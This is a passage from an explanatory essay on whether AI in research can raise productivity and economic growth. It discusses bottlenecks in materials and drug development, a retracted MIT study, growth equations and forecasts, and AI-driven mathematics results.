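Even if s is infinite, the speed-up can't exceed 1/u, so a tenfold gain requires that at most a tenth of the original time stays unaccelerated. Cutting 20 years to two would require the steps that AI and robots don't speed up to take no more than two years in total.

Suppose a material takes 20 years to develop: five to design it, five to make and test it in the laboratory, and ten to prove that it lasts and learn to manufacture it. This split is invented, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If AI makes design instantaneous, 15 years remain, and development is only a third faster. If robots also make the laboratory work ten times faster, the total falls to 10.5 years. That would be very valuable, but development would still be less than twice as fast.

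At the A-Lab's pace, trying one recipe for each of the 381,000 crystals on DeepMind's list would take about 50 years. Better predictions can help researchers choose which crystals to try first, but a longer list on its own only adds to the backlog that Correa-Baena and colleagues described in 2018.

The latest general-purpose models haven't removed this bottleneck. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a test by the startup Discovered Materials, models look for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chip makers need to stack memory on top of processors. All seven of the 2026 models tested found new candidates by calculation, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run, but only one candidate from all seven models had a plausible route to synthesis. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that materials science has too little data, and synthesis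 is too complicated, for AI to succeed without deep chemical knowledge.

One response is to generate the missing data. Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million in 2025, is building its own laboratories to do this. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a coauthor of both the DeepMind and A-Lab papers. According to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), the company released its first model in September 2026, after training it on results from its own laboratory. The model interprets X-ray patterns, and it beat GPT-6 Astra on a test the company designed. Leeman and colleagues had called for a reliable AI tool for this task after seeing what went wrong at the A-Lab. The model should make AI-driven laboratories more trustworthy, although developing a better battery takes much more than identifying a powder correctly.

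### The paper that MIT disowned

For a few months, direct evidence seemed to show that AI made a whole research department more productive. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper about an American company with more than 1,000 researchers that had introduced an AI tool. According to The Decoder, he claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product innovations.

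These figures fit Rotman's argument closely. They covered every stage from idea to product, and the gains were smaller at later stages, as one would expect if AI helped most with the early steps. Economists discussed the paper widely before any journal had accepted it.

MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom the student had thanked in a footnote, had reported their concerns to the university. They said that nobody should rely on the findings. The site that hosted the paper then removed it, according to an editor's note on The Atlantic's podcast episode about the study, *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025).

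MIT did not publish its investigation, so outsiders can't tell exactly what was wrong. The 44% figure isn't evidence that AI helps or that it doesn't. Studies of single laboratories and lists of predicted crystals can't replace it, because they don't measure how much AI increases what a company gets from its research as a whole.

### Drug candidates and medicines

Rotman's article opens in Regina Barzilay's office. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), she and her colleagues measured whether each of 2,335 compounds stopped the bacterium E. coli from growing, then trained a neural network on the results. They used the network to search about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates, and it identified halicin, a molecule that other researchers had studied as a diabetes treatment. Halicin killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cleared infections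 in mice. The team then used the network to search more than 107 million other molecules, tested 23 of them, and found that eight worked against bacteria.

A search like this can save chemists a great deal of work, but it only produces a candidate. Most candidates fail to become medicines because they are not both safe and effective in people.

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, has got much further. Insilico used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with, hoping to treat a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety, so the benefit is promising but uncertain. Insilico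 dosed the first patient in a larger Phase 3 trial in September 2026.

Finding better drug candidates could matter more than finding them faster. If one in ten drugs entering human trials succeeds, a company has to pay for ten sets of trials to get one medicine, even if AI finds the ten candidates in a day instead of several years. If AI instead raises the success rate to two in ten, the company has to pay for only five. One drug, such as rentosertib, isn't enough to tell whether AI will raise the success rate, because measuring that rate takes many drugs.

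## Could AI in research restore economic growth?

Rotman's thesis that AI might matter most as a research tool came from Cockburn and colleagues, who circulated their paper in March 2018, eleven months before his article. They thought the effect of using AI in research could eventually "come to dominate the direct effect" of using it in products and services.

### A tool for making other inventions

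The idea of a method of invention comes from the economist Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn. Double-cross hybridization gave breeders a way to produce a different variety for each location, rather than one better variety for all farmers, and then to do the same with other crops. Cockburn and colleagues add the example of lenses, which were useful in spectacles but had a much larger effect in microscopes and telescopes.

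Many methods of invention are useful in only a few fields. Genetically engineered mice, for example, changed biomedical research but don't help engineers design aircraft. Cockburn and colleagues thought deep learning was unusual because it is a method of invention that might also be a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries use, that prompts further innovation in those industries, and that keeps improving. They argued that the few earlier inventions that were both had enormous effects on growth.

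To test this, they collected about 96,000 AI publications from 1990 to 2015 and sorted them by field. Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, papers on machine learning rose by 18% in computer science, but by 51% in chemistry, 105% in materials science, 123% in medicine and 133% in biology. By 2015 nearly two thirds of all AI publications were outside computer science.

So scientists in many fields were trying the tool, as one would expect of a general-purpose technology, but the numbers can't show whether it made them more productive. The patents were much less varied than the papers. Of 13,615 AI patents granted from 1990 to 2014, 77% were in computing and fewer than 1% in chemicals.

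Cockburn and colleagues worried about who would own the data. Anyone can use the basic algorithms, but a network's predictions depend on its training examples, and the company with the best collection could stay ahead of its rivals for years. Those rivals would then spend money gathering much the same data, and nobody could train a network on all of it. Cockburn and colleagues saw plenty of new companies entering the field at the time, but they still recommended rules that encourage sharing. The concern applies well to materials, where Periodic Labs, for example, has an obvious reason to keep its laboratory data to itself.

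### Why better predictions save experiments

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Commercial Innovation*, describe more exactly how prediction could help. They treat an invention as a combination of existing ideas. With A ideas there are 2^A possible combinations, and a scientist who has already tried D of them has 2^A − D left. (A is a count of ideas here, and has nothing to do with the A in Bloom's equation.) If G of the remaining combinations work, a scientist testing at random succeeds with probability:

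G / (2^A − D)

Twenty ideas yield about a million combinations. If ten of those combinations work, random testing finds one success in roughly 100,000 attempts. AI ranks the combinations so that the scientist can start with the most promising, and a perfect ranking would put the ten that work at the top.

This is more encouraging than a materials project in which AI speeds up only the design stage, because here the scientist also needs fewer tests. But the gain depends entirely on how good the ranking is.

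### What a one-off improvement does to growth

Bloom's equation makes it possible to work out what such a tool would be worth to the whole economy:

TFP growth = αA^(−β) × S

A is again the level of technology and S the effective number of researchers. If AI makes every researcher twice as productive, α doubles, and growth doubles at first. But faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth slows until A^(−β) is half of what it would otherwise have been. Growth is then back at its old rate, and TFP is higher than it would have been by a factor of 2^(1/β). With a β of 3.4, that is an increase of about 23%.

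The table shows the path, assuming that research effort keeps rising by 4.3% a year, as it has since the 1930s, and that TFP would otherwise grow by 1.3%.

| | α doubles | α rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth at first | 2.5% a year | 12.6% a year |
| TFP growth after 10 years | 1.9% a year | 3.1% a year |
| TFP compared with its old path after 10 years | 9% higher | 52% higher |
| After 20 years | 14% higher | 71% higher |
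| Eventually | 23% higher | 97% higher |

An economy that is permanently 23% more productive is much richer, but a single improvement, however large, doesn't permanently restore faster growth.

For that, α has to keep rising:

long-run growth = (growth of α + growth of S) / β

Raising TFP growth by one percentage point requires α to grow an extra 3.4% a year. AI would therefore have to double research productivity, relative to what it would otherwise have been, about every 20 years indefinitely. AI has improved fast enough to make that believable for a decade or two. It might also have to make up for slower growth in the number of researchers. If that number stopped growing, α would have to rise by 4.3% a year just to keep TFP growth at 1.3%.

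The calculation makes two generous assumptions. The first is that an idea raises TFP as soon as somebody has it, but a new material can take 15 years or more to reach the market. The second is that AI helps all research equally. If AI doubled research productivity only in industries that produce half of TFP growth, the eventual gain would be closer to 11%.

The exact value of β matters less. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent figure of 2.86, based on Bloom's published paper. That value would raise the eventual gain from a doubling to 27%.

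### If AI does the research itself

So far, researchers have used AI as a tool. The case for much faster growth starts from the possibility that AI could do the research itself. S would then depend on the supply of computers and software instead of trained people, and better technology would increase that supply. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones discuss the extreme version, a "singularity" in which AI improves itself and growth has no upper limit.

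Bloom's equation gives a rough test of when growth would accelerate. Each 1% rise in TFP lowers research productivity by about 3.4%, so growth speeds up if the same rise increases the number of researchers by more than 3.4%. Human researchers can't meet this condition for long, since an economy that is 1% richer can pay for roughly 1% more research. Artificial researchers might meet it, since chip density grew by 35% a year while US TFP grew by about 1.5%.

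The main reply is that research consists of many tasks, and the slowest ones set the pace. Aghion, Jones and Jones take this idea from the economist William Baumol. In the words of an IESE Business School summary of their work, growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that such bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas.

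The limit is calculated the same way as for a materials project. If half the work of research stays as slow as it is now, research productivity can at most double, which would eventually raise TFP by 23%, according to the table above. If only a tenth of the work stays slow, research productivity can rise tenfold and TFP roughly doubles. If AI and robots can do everything, this limit disappears, so automating the last few tasks matters far more than automating the first few. A lot depends on whether machines can take over furnace work, animal studies and clinical trials.

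But the bottleneck argument is stronger against infinite growth than against a boom. Even if a tenth of the work stayed as slow as before, TFP could be about 50% higher after ten years. The United States has not had a comparable ten-year gain since at least the 1930s.

Aghion and his coauthors also mention that AI could slow growth or even end it. If some steps in research still need people, AI could make it so easy to copy or overtake a rival's invention that companies stop paying for human research. This result is only theoretical, but it fits well with the evidence from Ando and his coauthors that innovations now become obsolete sooner.

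### Seven hours a week, and 32 theorems

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on more research.

If researchers who work 45 hours a week can now do the same work in 38 and use the other seven equally well, research productivity rises by 18%. According to the equation, that adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the first decade and leaves TFP 5% higher in the end. This is a real gain, but well short of what Rotman hoped for.

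The estimate may also be too high, since people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and time saved at a desk may not produce more discoveries. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages.

OpenAI's data are consistent with this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. That should help with the burden of knowledge Ben Jones describes, since much of it is reading, but it does little for scientists waiting for laboratory equipment such as a furnace. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to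 speed up discovery in their field, but they had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so their optimism is unsurprising.

Mathematics shows what can happen in a field that doesn't need physical experiments. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) tracks the 100 open problems mentioned most often in mathematicians' papers. During a wave of AI results, 32 of them were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a year. The most famous result of the wave was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models.

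Thirty-two problems in half a year is 16 times the previous record pace. AI can do nearly the whole job in mathematics, because a proof needs no raw materials and a computer can check it. This pace is the best evidence so far that research productivity can rise more than tenfold once no slow step remains. It is much weaker evidence about economic growth. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* in October that he knew of no direct practical use for the hundreds of results OpenAI had just released, though he had no doubt that some of their ideas would eventually prove useful.

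### Do the forecasts count faster research?

The best-known forecasts of AI's effect on productivity leave out the very thing Rotman wrote about. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.07 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel expect 0.68. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that both use the same formula:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share

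Acemoglu's inputs are 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%, which multiply to 0.66% over the decade. Aghion and Bunel use 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% and get 6.8%. The result is about ten times larger because their figures are higher for every input, and the differences multiply.

The formula doesn't include new ideas. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu names only two changes that would considerably change his estimate, one being AI that can discover "new materials, new drugs or new services". Aghion and Bunel also exclude the production of ideas. For that reason Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel call 0.68 a lower bound in *Ignore the doomsayers*, but they admit that it also ignores obstacles such as weak competition among AI companies. Those obstacles could make the true figure lower, so 0.68 isn't a lower bound.

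AI's effect on research, which these forecasts leave out, could add more to growth than the effects they count. If AI doubled research productivity in every field, the 9% gain after ten years would average almost 0.9 percentage points a year, more than Aghion and Bunel's median for everything else. Even the seven hours a week would add more than Acemoglu's whole forecast.

Korinek and colleagues do include research, and their result goes against Rotman. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Nearly all of that growth comes from automating ordinary work. Faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because its benefits take decades to build up. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Charles Jones, who worked with Bloom on the original measurements, is a coauthor.

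That number is small partly because of how the economists set up their model. In it, AI doesn't change the share of GDP that goes to research, so AI speeds up research only by making the whole economy bigger. Rotman claimed that AI would help research in particular. The economists also leave out advances in robotics and most of the feedback between research and automation, and they describe their estimate of the research effect as a likely lower bound. The estimate is good evidence that research won't drive growth before 2030, but weak evidence about 2040.

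Most experts don't expect AI to change growth dramatically, even over the longer period. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists and AI specialists. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), they expected GDP growth to stay close to today's rate. When told to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, they predicted growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. They disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

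One reason for caution is that the obstacle to growth may come after invention, as Fort and her coauthors found. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies their finding to AI.

The economist Diane Coyle adds a reason based on demand in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). When technology makes something very cheap, its share of the economy shrinks. Between the mid-19th and late 20th centuries, the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to less than half a second, and electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP. Coyle accepts that AI might greatly speed up discovery in health, materials or energy, but thinks the effect on growth will depend on how much people value the discoveries. People would value a better battery highly.

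### The productivity figures

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder when business is good. By that measure, productivity grew by 0.2% over the year. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a quarterly change expressed as an annual rate and the second is the change from the same quarter a year earlier. Both are below the roughly 3% a year by which output per hour grew during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

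Frey blames the time people spend checking what AI produces. That may explain why AI has done little for office work, but the figures are too early to test Rotman's idea. They end before the mathematics results of 2026. New materials also usually take 15 to 20 years to reach the market, so one that an AI proposed on the day his article appeared in 2019 would arrive between 2034 and 2039.
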